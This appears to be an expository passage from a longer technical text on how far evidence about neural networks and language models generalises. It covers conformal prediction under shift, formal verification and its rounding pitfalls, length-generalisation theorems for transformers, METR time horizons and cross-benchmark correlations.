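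A small labelled sample can do as well as the critic. With about 100 randomly chosen, labelled new inputs, the same kind of inequality gives a 99% upper bound 15 points above the measured error, assuming only random sampling. The critic is worth training mainly when even 100 labels are hard to get, or when there are many new domains to check.

Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that with more than two classes, the formula Rosenfeld and Garg used to train the critic can fail to maximise disagreement, even with unlimited data. With ten classes, the critic should disagree on any input that is more common in the new domain than in the old one, but a critic that is perfect by this formula still agrees on inputs that are less than 1.8 times as common. A critic that disagrees too little makes the bound too low. A corrected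 formula found the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 comparisons, but with either formula, the bounds failed more often than they should have when *δ* was small.

### Sets of answers instead of single answers

*Conformal prediction* doesn't limit a network's error. It gives several answers when one isn't reliable enough, so that the set contains the right answer with a chosen probability. For 90% and 99 labelled examples, it works like this:

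1. Score each example by how badly the right answer fits the network's output, for instance one minus the probability that the network gave it.
2. Find the 90th smallest score.
3. For a new input, output every answer that scores no higher than that.

If the new input comes from the same distribution as the examples, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the right answer is in the set at least 90% of the time. This guarantee holds for any network, but a poor network produces large sets. The 90% is an average over all inputs, so the rate can be lower at night than by day.

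The argument about ranks fails when the distribution shifts, but Tibshirani and colleagues make it valid again under covariate shift by giving each example its importance weight. They tested this on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections, predicting ranges of values instead of sets of answers. With a target of 90%, the ranges contained the true value 90.2% of the time without a shift and 82.2% after one. Weighting raised this to 90.8%, although results varied more between trials because the effective sample was smaller. The researchers knew the true weights because they had created the shift, whereas a developer would have to estimate them. The method also requires the old domain to include every kind of input that occurs in the new one.

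The method also counts the new input's weight and treats its score as infinitely bad. If the examples are 18 day images and 2 night images, their weights add up to 20. A new night image adds 6, so its share is 6/26, or 23%. This is more than the 10% that the method may leave out, so the set has to include every possible answer, which makes it valid but uninformative.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also describes a weighted method for label shift. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) uses weights fixed in advance, so it doesn't require knowing how the inputs have changed. But its guarantee weakens by an amount that depends on how much the domains differ, and measuring that difference requires correct answers from the new domain.

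### How much of this applies to large language models

Conformal prediction has come closest to applying to current language models, because it treats the model as a black box. It is hard to estimate the weights, which measure how much more common a given prompt is in one domain than in another. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, consider it infeasible to do this from the prompts themselves, so they convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and estimate the weights from those. They also replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight among the examples, so that it can't force the prediction set to include every possible answer.

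On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the weighted sets contained the right answer more reliably than unweighted ones did. The weights can correct only for differences preserved in the lists of numbers that represent the prompts, and two prompts with similar meanings may differ greatly in difficulty. Open-ended requests also lack the short list of possible answers that multiple-choice questions have, so it is less clear how to score an answer or measure the size of a set.

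The other guarantees apply less widely. A class of models as flexible as large language models can probably tell most pairs of domains apart, which would make the divergence in the Ben-David bound too large for the bound to be useful. The guarantees for learners that may refuse to predict cover much smaller networks, and those learners build their own predictors. A critic could work for a language model that chooses among fixed options, if the developer can see its output scores. In open-ended writing, two different answers may both be right, so disagreement does not imply an error. An agent's later inputs also depend on its earlier actions, so inputs collected with one model may not represent those that another will receive.

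Reweighting by named categories is easier to apply. Suppose 5% of a test's 1,000 prompts are in Spanish, but 40% of the prompts users write are. Each Spanish prompt gets a weight of 8 and each of the others 0.63, which gives an effective sample size of about 280. The estimate is sound if the Spanish prompts in the test resemble those that users write. Its precision depends mostly on the 50 Spanish prompts, so adding more of them would improve precision much faster than adding prompts in other languages.

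## What a formal proof covers, and when short inputs settle long ones

The statistical guarantees limit how often a network is wrong on average. That isn't enough when a single error could cause a collision, or when an attacker is looking for inputs that the network gets wrong. *Neural network verification* uses a computer to search for proofs that a network behaves correctly on every input in a region. Such a proof covers inputs the network hasn't received yet, whereas a proof checker can check one answer after the network has given it.

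### Every input in a region

A verification problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. The verifier tries either to prove that every input in the region gives an output with that property or to find a *counterexample*, an input in the region whose output lacks it.

A common benchmark is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network takes five numbers that describe an encounter and scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. A proof might show that a left turn never has the lowest score in a region defined by certain ranges of distance, angle and speed. The proof applies to every input in that region, unlike a test case in a coverage cell.

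For image classifiers, the region usually surrounds a single photograph. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, each from 0 to 255. If each value may stay the same, rise by one step or fall by one step, there are up to 3^3072 possible images, a number with more than 1,400 digits. The property to be proved is that the network gives all of them the same label.

### Bounds and case splits

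No verifier could run the network on that many images, so it calculates limits on the outputs instead. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, use an example that is small enough to check by hand. The network has two inputs, *x* and *y*, both between 0 and 1, and its output is

max(0, *x* + *y*) + max(0, *x* − *y*).

Suppose we want to prove that the output never exceeds 2.5. The first term is at most 2 and the second at most 1, so the output is at most 3. This limit is correct but too loose, because the first term reaches its maximum only when *y* = 1 and the second only when *y* = 0.

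Splitting the problem into two cases removes the slack. If *x* is at least *y*, the second term is *x* − *y* and the output is 2*x*, which is at most 2. If *x* is less than *y*, the second term is zero and the output is *x* + *y*, which is less than 2. The output is at most 2 in both cases, which proves the property.

The most successful verifiers calculate limits on a network's output and split a case whenever the limits are too loose. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, each of which can be on or off, so a proof could require 2^300 cases. Across a small region of inputs, many units stay on or stay off, and those need no split. This is one reason most proofs about large networks concern small regions.

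A verifier is *sound* if everything it proves is true and *complete* if it can prove every true property. Even a complete verifier may run out of time, so a failure to prove a property doesn't show that the property is false.

### What verifiers could handle in 2025

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report results for seven tools on 25 sets of problems. These are some of the sets:

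| Problem set | Parameters per network | Region |
|---|---|---|
| Cersyve, control of simple machines | 1,000–4,000 | Every state of a system with 2–6 variables |
| safeNLP, classifying sentences | 4,000 | A box around the rewordings of one sentence |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight variables |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of 1/255 to every value in one image |
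| MetaRoom, recognising indoor objects | 466,000–7.4 million | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 mm |
| VGGNet-16, classifying photographs | 138 million | Changes to one pixel, several or all of them |

The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 1,493 properties and found counterexamples to 1,082 others in the main part of the competition. These counts aren't estimates of how often networks are robust, because the people who prepared the problems had removed easily verified images from several sets. For the vision transformers, they had also removed images for which an attack quickly found a counterexample.

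A proof that the label stays the same also does not establish that the label is correct. The two vision transformers in the competition classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. A verifier can prove that such a network labels a cat as a dog under every small change to the image.

### Around one input, or everywhere

A network is *locally robust* at an input if no change up to a chosen size alters its answer. Proving this for 100 photographs covers only a small region around each one, and a user's next photograph will almost certainly lie outside all of them. Attempting the proof on a random sample of 100 photographs would let us estimate the share of future photographs where the network is provably robust. If 60 of the 100 proofs succeed, the 95% Wilson interval for that share runs from about 50% to 69%. This estimate is again a statistical inference, even though each success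 in the sample is a proof.

*Global robustness* requires the same thing at every input in the domain. No useful classifier can meet this requirement in its simplest form, because a network that labels some inputs "cat" and others "dog" has a boundary between them, and two inputs on opposite sides of it can be arbitrarily close together.

Athavale and colleagues avoid this by using the network's confidence. Their weaker definition requires the network to give two close inputs the same label only when it is confident about both. Suppose the network is 95% confident that an image shows a dog but, after a small change to the image, 60% confident that it shows a cat. With a threshold of 80%, this isn't a violation, because an operator could send every answer below 80% to a person. A stricter definition applies when the network is confident about either input, so this pair would violate it.

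Global proofs are harder because they have to cover every pair of nearby inputs. An earlier method handled networks with at most 15 ReLU units. Athavale and colleagues tracked both inputs through the network together and bounded the difference between them at each layer. This made the calculation precise enough to verify networks with up to 500 units.

For one ACAS Xu network, the researchers proved the stricter property for changes of up to 0.001 in each scaled input. The proof took 182 seconds with a confidence threshold of 99% and almost two hours at 70%, and the tool ran out of time at 60%. For a network that recognises people's activities from 561 sensor readings, the proof took only 1.4 seconds at the 60% threshold, even though this network has more units. Its training had penalised large weights, which may have made it easier to verify. When they allowed changes of 0.01 instead, the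 tool found two similar inputs that this network labelled differently, with more than 60% confidence in each label.

"Global" means everywhere in the stated domain, which may be small. For ACAS Xu, two of the scaled inputs could vary between −0.5 and 0.5, but the other three were confined to intervals about 0.08, 0.05 and 0.05 wide. The result doesn't cover encounters outside those intervals.

### Inputs outside the region

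A proof of correctness shows only that the region's term in the error sum is zero. If 30% of aircraft encounters fall in the region, overall accuracy could still be anywhere from 30% to 100%.

A region of small pixel changes covers practically none of the possible images, and it excludes many changes that matter. Contrast dye alters parts of a CT scan by far more than 1/255, and moving a camera by a centimetre can change nearly every pixel. Some problem sets therefore define the region differently. In one, a second network generates road images from five numbers, including the distance to the vehicle ahead. The verifier treats the two networks as one and checks every combination of the five numbers within small ranges. This covers changes that people care about, but only as they appear in generated images. Extending the proof to camera images requires assuming that the generator can produce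 everything relevant that a camera would record.

The safeNLP problems raise the same difficulty for language. Their designers took sentences, such as a user asking whether a chatbot is human, reworded each one, and converted the rewordings to lists of 30 numbers. The region to be verified is the smallest box that contains all the lists for one sentence. A proof covers every point in the box, including points that correspond to no sentence, but a new rewording may fall outside the box, where the proof does not apply.

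### Exact arithmetic and real hardware

A proof can also fail to apply inside its own region, because verifiers usually analyse a network as if it calculated with exact numbers. Computers round. Ordinary double-precision numbers have 53 binary digits, which is one too few to store 2^53 + 1, so a computer can round that sum down to 2^53. The order of a calculation then affects its result:

- 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1.
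- 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) uses this example to distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier that adds the numbers in the first order gets 1 without rounding and correctly proves that the exact sum is 1. If a network answers "yes" whenever the sum is above 0.5, the verifier has proved that the answer is "yes". A computer that adds in the second order will still answer "no". More precise arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help, because the error arises in the computer that runs the network.

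Engineers often can't tell in advance which order that computer will use. Parallel processors split long sums into pieces, and the order in which they combine the pieces can vary between machines and even between runs. Szász and colleagues knew of no verifier that was sound under those conditions.

The effect appeared in the 2025 competition, where some counterexamples violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the results twice. They counted 62 results as wrong or unsupported when they accepted only counterexamples that worked exactly on their own machine, and 495 when they allowed a tolerance of one millionth. Most of the 495 came from SobolBox, which relies on sampling and can report a false property as proved, but the count for the other tools also rose, from 7 to 58.

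Rounding matters most when a proof has almost no margin. If engineers can bound how far rounding moves the outputs, they can prove the property with a margin larger than that bound. Szász and colleagues also mention fixed-point arithmetic, which stores each value with a set number of digits after the point and allows a known bound on the rounding error.

### Accuracy over 16.8 million inputs

A proof can establish how often a network's answers are right, whereas robustness proofs show that the answers don't change. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) does this for small transformers that read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, few enough to check them all. The researchers trained 151 networks with different random seeds, and average accuracy over the whole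 domain was 99.92%.

Running a network on every input proves how well it performs, but each additional number in the input multiplies the work by 64. Gross and colleagues looked for shorter proofs by first working out how the networks find the largest number. Each network gives larger numbers more attention, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies the number that gets the most. The order of the numbers has little effect.

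This explanation reduces the number of cases. The researchers proved that if a network is right on certain simplified versions of an input, it is right on the input itself. The simplified versions keep the input's largest and last numbers and use at most one of its other numbers, so the proof needs to consider combinations of three numbers instead of four. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation and consider only two numbers at a time.

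| Method | Arithmetic operations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers, best method | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Combinations of two numbers, cruder limits | 2 million | 34.9% |

The networks are the same in every row, so the lower figures reflect looser proofs. As with the limit of 3 in the two-input example, the proofs are loose because they treat quantities separately and so have to allow for worst cases that can't occur together. The cruder version in the last row minimises two quantities separately even though both depend on the same number.

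Across 102 proof strategies, the shorter proofs tended to rely on a more detailed explanation of the network. Among proofs of similar length, the limits were tighter for networks that fitted the explanation more closely. Unexplained parts of a network weaken a proof even when they have little effect, because the proof must allow for their small errors combining in the worst possible way. Over several steps, this can reduce the proved accuracy almost to zero. These networks had one layer and a very simple task, but Gross and colleagues expect such errors to be a problem in larger networks too.

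### Strings of any length

A network that adds numbers or checks whether brackets match can receive inputs of any length, so nobody can test it on its whole domain. Networks often fail at *length generalisation*, which is correct behaviour on inputs longer than any in training or testing. In experiments from 2021, language models with up to 3 billion parameters learned to add 15-digit numbers but could not add 20-digit ones. Models trained on 30-digit numbers could add some 60-digit ones.

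Goodman's riddle applies to length too, but a transformer of limited size can't follow every possible rule. It might be too small to implement a rule that behaves normally for a thousand symbols and then changes. If so, a long enough test could eliminate every wrong rule the network could follow.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, studied how long that test would have to be. They used C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs count symbols and compare the counts. For example, a program can recognise properly closed brackets nested at most four deep by checking that the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones stays between 0 and 4 and ends at 0. C-RASP programs recognise exactly the same sets of strings as transformers that round to a fixed number of digits everywhere except inside attention.

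For programs up to a given size, testing every string up to some finite length is always enough to tell apart any two that behave differently. There are finitely many such programs, and any two that differ have a shortest string on which they differ. The longest of these shortest strings sets the test length. Yang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can calculate that length, or even an upper limit on it, from the program size.

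### From an equation to a program

The proof uses Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Mathematicians have proved that no such method exists. Yang and colleagues showed that a computable test length would give such a method.

1. Break the equation into small ones of the forms *x* = *c*, *x* + *y* = *z* and *x* × *y* = *z*.
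2. Represent each number by a count of symbols, so that *x* = 3 becomes xxx. A program can check addition by comparing counts.
3. Represent multiplication by repeated blocks. For 3 × 2 = 6, the string is xxx zzz y ZZZ Y zzz y ZZZ Y, without the spaces. It contains three x's, two y's and six z's. The capital letters let the program check that every block is as long as the run of x's, using only counts.
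4. Join the strings for all the small equations, with a separator between them, and check that each variable has the same count wherever it appears.

The resulting program accepts some string if the equation has a solution and rejects every string if it doesn't. If someone could compute a test length sufficient to distinguish this program from one that always rejects, they could run both on every string up to that length. They would find a difference exactly when the equation has a solution. Since nobody can decide this for all equations, nobody can compute the test length.

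The programs in the proof need only two levels of counting, so the result already applies to transformers with two layers. It concerns the worst case, so it doesn't imply that a particular network fails on long inputs or that nobody can prove a particular network correct. Earlier researchers had found computable test lengths for programs with one level of counting and for some restricted programs with two.

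However, a transformer that also rounds inside attention, as transformers do on real computers, can count only up to some threshold, because attention weights in a long input can become so small that they round to zero. Yang and colleagues proved that testing such a network on inputs up to a length exponential in its size is enough to settle its behavior on longer ones, and that in the worst case the test length can't be much shorter. For example, a program that accepts only a string of exactly one million a's can store that number in 20 binary digits, but on every shorter string it behaves like a program that rejects everything.

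### Agreement up to length *C*

In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) proved that if two of these fixed-precision transformers give the same outputs on every string up to a length *C*, they give the same outputs on strings of any length. They also gave explicit values for *C*. One of the two transformers can be the trained network and the other a network that always gives the right answer.

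The argument replaces the networks with an *automaton*, a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a limited number of states. A transformer of this kind can't erase anything from its record of earlier symbols, so the matching automaton never returns to a state it has left. The rest of the argument is short:

1. Build one automaton that follows both networks. It enters a special state, "disagree", as soon as their outputs differ, and stays there.
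2. Take any string that leads to "disagree", however long.
3. Delete every symbol that left the automaton in the same state. The remaining symbols take it through the same sequence of states, so the shortened string also ends in "disagree".
4. The automaton never revisits a state, so the shortened string can't have more symbols than the longest possible chain of moves. *C* is an upper limit on that chain.

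Suppose one network answers "yes" once it has read an a and later a b, and another answers "yes" once it has read an a, then a b, then another a. They disagree on bbbaaab. The first three b's and the second and third a's change nothing. Deleting those symbols leaves ab, on which the networks also disagree.

Henry and colleagues give two formulas for *C* and use the smaller value. One of them is

*C* = (*rL* + *s*)! / ((*rL*)! × *s*!),

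where *L* is the number of layers in the trained network, *s* is the number of different symbols, and *r* is a constant that depends on the numerical precision. If *rL* = 10 and there are two symbols, *C* is 66. There are about 1.5 × 10^20 strings of up to 66 symbols, and checking a billion of them each second would take about 4,700 years. With ten symbols instead of two, the formula gives a length of 184,756.

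Even these examples are optimistic, because the constants are very large at the precision developers normally use for training. Henry and colleagues say their results predict how the required length grows but don't yet give realistic values for particular networks.

### A few hundred random strings

A weaker conclusion takes far less testing. Suppose the two networks disagree on at most a share *ε* of random strings of up to *K* symbols, where

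*K* ≥ *s* × (*C* + ln(1/*ε*) + √(ln²(1/*ε*) + 2*C* × ln(1/*ε*))).

Henry and colleagues proved that they then disagree on less than 3*ε* of random strings up to any greater length. With *C* = 66, two symbols and *ε* = 1%, *K* is 192. By the earlier rule of 3/*n*, about 300 random strings without an error are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most 1% at this length and therefore below 3% at every greater length.

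Short strings are enough because random symbols usually soon bring the automaton to a state it can never leave. Until then, each new symbol has at least a one in *s* chance of moving it to a different state. With two symbols (*s* = 2), 192 steps would produce at least 96 moves on average if the automaton could keep moving, but it can make at most 66. Nearly every random string has therefore brought it to a permanent state by then, and further symbols can't change the outcome.

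For the same reason, the guarantee barely limits errors on unusual strings. A network could be wrong on every long string of only a's and still have a tiny error rate, because such strings almost never come up at random. Real text isn't random. Henry and colleagues show the theorem can extend to some other distributions, provided they produce enough long strings that take the automaton to a final state.

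The same reasoning applies to choosing training data. When *C* is 66, a random string of 66 symbols might have only a 1 in 2^66 chance of passing through a chain of 66 moves, while a string of 132 symbols has about an even chance. Doubling the length can therefore help more than multiplying the number of strings by a billion. The researchers trained transformers on three kinds of task and tested them on strings five times as long as those in training. The networks often needed far fewer training strings when the strings were longer, as the theory predicts.

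Several assumptions keep these theorems from applying directly to deployed language models. They require knowing the size of the trained network and an upper limit on the size of the ideal one. An ideal network of this kind must also exist, which rules out tasks as simple as deciding whether a long string has more a's than b's. The theorems also exclude *positional encodings*, which most language models use to represent each symbol's position in the input. Henry and colleagues extend the theorems to networks in which some attention heads attend only to nearby symbols, but the required length is then greater.

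### A memory with a known range

Position signals are a problem because long inputs contain positions that were absent from training. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2027; preprint, November 2026) proves that no training length determines how a learner that uses position will answer on all longer inputs. The paper also reports that a transformer that reversed 40-symbol strings perfectly did no better than chance on 50-symbol strings.

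He and Wu built a different kind of network, in which a small trained *controller* uses a memory organised by clocks. Each clock is a set of rings that step round together. Rings with 3 and 4 positions return to the same combination after 12 steps, and rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions do so after 2,310. The controller gets no information about a clock's current combination. It can only move the clock and retrieve what it stored the last time the clock showed that combination. To reverse a string, it moves a clock forward with each symbol it receives and back with each symbol it outputs. This involves only eight different situations, all of which occur in strings of one or two symbols.

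The product of the ring sizes is the memory's *range*. A theorem guarantees that as long as the controller never has to look back that far, it behaves exactly as it would with an unlimited clock. For reversal, the theory also predicts what happens beyond the range *R*. The controller starts to confuse moments that are *R* steps apart, and on random strings of *n* zeros and ones its accuracy should be

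(*R* + ½(*n* − *R*)) / *n*.

The predicted accuracy is 56% for a range of 60 and a string of 500 symbols. Measured accuracy differed from the predictions by 0.27 percentage points on average. Controllers trained on strings of at most five symbols reversed a string of a million symbols without error after their rings were replaced, with no further training, by rings with a range of 1,062,347.

Henry and colleagues study a standard kind of network and find that the exact test is impractically long. He and Wu get a precise range by designing the memory themselves, so their theorem doesn't apply to ordinary transformers. It also doesn't guarantee that training finds the right rule. Of 30 controllers that learned their tasks on strings of up to 40 symbols, 27 were at least 99% accurate on average at lengths of 41 to 500. Controllers trained to add binary numbers on inputs of up to ten symbols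 learned a rule that matched addition on those inputs but gave wrong answers on longer ones. Controllers trained on inputs of up to twenty symbols correctly added at least 99.2% of pairs of hundred-digit binary numbers.

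## Whether skill at one kind of task predicts skill at another

He and Wu's controllers learned to add short numbers and then had to add longer ones. In claims about large language models, the claimed domain usually includes whole kinds of task that were absent from the test. For example, a company reports that its model solved difficult maths problems or fixed software bugs, and readers conclude that the model is good at reasoning in general, or that it could soon do most office work. The bridging assumption is that a model good at one kind of task is also good at others.

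### Measuring tasks by the time people need

Comparing skill at maths with skill at browsing the web requires a scale that covers both. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures each task by how long a human expert needs to complete it. A model's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

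METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It then runs each model six times per task and fits the curve

logit(*p*) = *β* × log₂(*h* / *t*),

where *p* is the probability of success, *t* is the task's length for people, *h* is the horizon and *β* measures how strongly success depends on length. When *t* equals *h*, the logarithm is zero and *p* is 50%. Each doubling of *t* multiplies the odds of failure by *e*^*β*. On METR's software tasks *β* averages about 0.6, so the odds of failure grow 1.8 times. A model with a 100-minute horizon would succeed on 65% of 50-minute tasks, 35% of 200-minute tasks and 14% of 800-minute tasks.

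The horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. The same model would reach 80% success only on tasks of about 20 minutes, and 99% only on tasks of about 30 seconds. METR publishes 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, because measuring the latter would take many more tasks, all very short.

Length is also only part of what makes a task hard. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

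### Nine benchmarks in July 2025

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that it had doubled about every seven months across 12 models released since 2019. They used only software and research tasks. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* used published scores on nine benchmarks to look for similar trends in other domains.

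Many benchmarks publish only an overall percentage. For those, METR assumed a *β* of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce the published score. For example, if half of a benchmark's tasks take people 10 minutes and the other half take 160, a model that scores 50% gets a horizon of 40 minutes, although no task takes 40 minutes. These estimates are rough, and METR asks readers to treat any single benchmark's result as noisy.

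| Kind of task | Horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, programming contests, maths contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | METR used a different method | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

Performance on computer use was far behind but improving about as fast. With a doubling every four months, a fifty-fold gap is a lag of just under two years. Some of the gap may have come from poor tools, since the OSWorld paper, which introduced a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, attributes 75% of failed examples to inaccurate mouse clicks.

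Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a video's length is a poor measure of the work involved because a person can skip through a long video to find the answer.

METR expected time horizons to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. The nine benchmarks barely tested the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

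### METR's figures in 2026

Since then, models have outgrown METR's tests. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or longer, but it had timed people on only five of those. In March, METR (2026) reported that results were becoming more sensitive to choices in the analysis. Correcting one mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. From May, METR warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks without finding an upper limit to the model's abilities.

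In November, METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. That fits the earlier trend well. Going from 100 minutes in July 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026 takes 4.6 doublings in 16 months, or one every 3.5 months. At its 2025 pace, self-driving would have improved 1.7-fold over the same period, compared with 24-fold for software.

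The growth rate of METR's time horizons is better established than their level. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, redid the analysis treating human completion times as uncertain. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

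Equal multiples of time may not be equal steps in difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 models to estimate how a task's difficulty rises with the time it takes a human. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) argues more broadly that no existing measure of AI ability has units of constant size, so nobody can tell from charts of these measures whether one model was a bigger advance than another.

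### One number behind many scores

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. *Factor analysis* estimates how much of this a single number per model could explain. It writes each model's score on each benchmark, after rescaling to a common mean and spread, as

score = *λ* × *g* + *e*.

The *common factor* *g* is a model's general ability, the *loading* *λ* is how strongly a benchmark depends on *g*, and *e* is the part specific to that model on that benchmark. If the values of *e* on two benchmarks are unrelated, the correlation between the benchmarks equals the product of their loadings.

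Suppose coding and maths scores correlate at 0.72, coding and science at 0.63, and maths and science at 0.56. A single factor, *g*, reproduces all three correlations if its loadings are 0.9 for coding, 0.8 for maths and 0.7 for science. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in scores that *g* explains, which is 81% for coding and 49% for science. Three loadings can fit most sets of three positive correlations, so testing whether one factor is enough requires a fourth benchmark. If computer use correlates at 0.54 with coding, its loading must be 0.6, and it should correlate at 0.48 with maths and 0.42 with science. If those last two correlations are near 0.1 instead, one factor is not enough.

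*Item response theory* applies the same idea to single questions:

logit(*p*) = *a* × (*θ* − *d*),

where *θ* is the model's ability, *d* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The mixed model that Keller and colleagues used is the special case in which *a* is the same for every question. METR's curve is another special case, in which human working time fixes the difficulty in advance, and Fithian's analysis relaxes exactly that assumption.

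A single ability score can closely predict models' results on METR's tasks. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) compared models' time horizons with their aggregate scores, calculated using item response theory. Across 14 reasoning models, the aggregate score explained 97.7% of the variation. In April, before METR had published a time horizon for Claude Mythos, Donahue used this fit to predict one of 16 hours. METR added an early version of the model in May, along with its warning about measurements above 16 hours, so the forecast was at the limit of what METR's suite could check.

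A close fit between two benchmarks is less informative than it looks, because newer models are better at nearly everything. Imagine 14 models, released one a month, and two benchmarks on which each model scores one point more than the last, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of half a point. One benchmark would explain about 97% of the variation in the other, even though a model that beats the trend on one is no more likely to beat it on the other. When Boglioni and colleagues removed the shared trend from their language tests, they found no consistent relationship.

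People can rely on the shared trend to predict whether next year's models will be better at both coding and maths, but to choose between two models released in the same month, they need evidence that a difference in one skill carries over to the other.

### Shared training, shared targets

The correlation could also come from developers' choices. They train on similar data with similar methods, and they compete for the same customers, many of them programmers. If every company works on coding and maths each year, scores on both will rise together whether or not either skill helps the other, and skills that nobody works on may stay where they were. Reynolds warns more generally that shared data or model lineage can make apparently independent evidence dependent.

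The choice of benchmarks adds to the problem. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve performance on them with reinforcement learning. Researchers may also tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon. A common factor extracted from existing benchmarks can't reflect correlations with tasks that nobody has turned into a benchmark.

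Small test sets make targeting even easier. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result for tasks of two to four hours was based on six samples, mostly from cybersecurity contests. A developer who trained on such contests could have lengthened a model's measured horizon without making the model better at other long tasks.

Some evidence suggests that skill does transfer between kinds of task. *WeirdML time horizons* found that time horizons doubled about every five months on a separate benchmark with different types of task, although language models had estimated the human times. The large companies probably did not all aim at that benchmark. But its tasks are still machine-learning problems that a model solves by writing code, so the result is stronger evidence of transfer within programming than beyond it.

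### Freelance work, unfamiliar games and a robot

Tests that are far from ordinary coding and maths are more informative, and several produced striking results in late 2026.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

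ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported that people could solve every puzzle and that frontier models scored under 1%. In November the foundation verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. That run used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models.

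In the same month, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid robot (*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*). The best model, Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes across ten tasks.

| Test | Earlier result | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5%, best agent, October 2025 | 41.3%, Fable 5.2 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard set-up | Under 1%, March 2026 | 79%, Fable 5.2; 70.3%, Astra |
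| ARC-AGI-3, adapted set-up | None | 100%, Astra |
| Simulated humanoid, ten tasks | None | 61 of 100 episodes, Astra |

The freelance projects give the best evidence of breadth, because clients chose them for their own reasons and a simple program can't grade most of them. A sixteenfold rise in 13 months is hard to explain if models improve only where a computer can check the answer. But Fable 5.2's 41.3% is an average over projects. The model could have a moderate chance on every kind of project, or it could nearly always succeed on some kinds and nearly always fail on others. A client with a particular project needs to know which is true.

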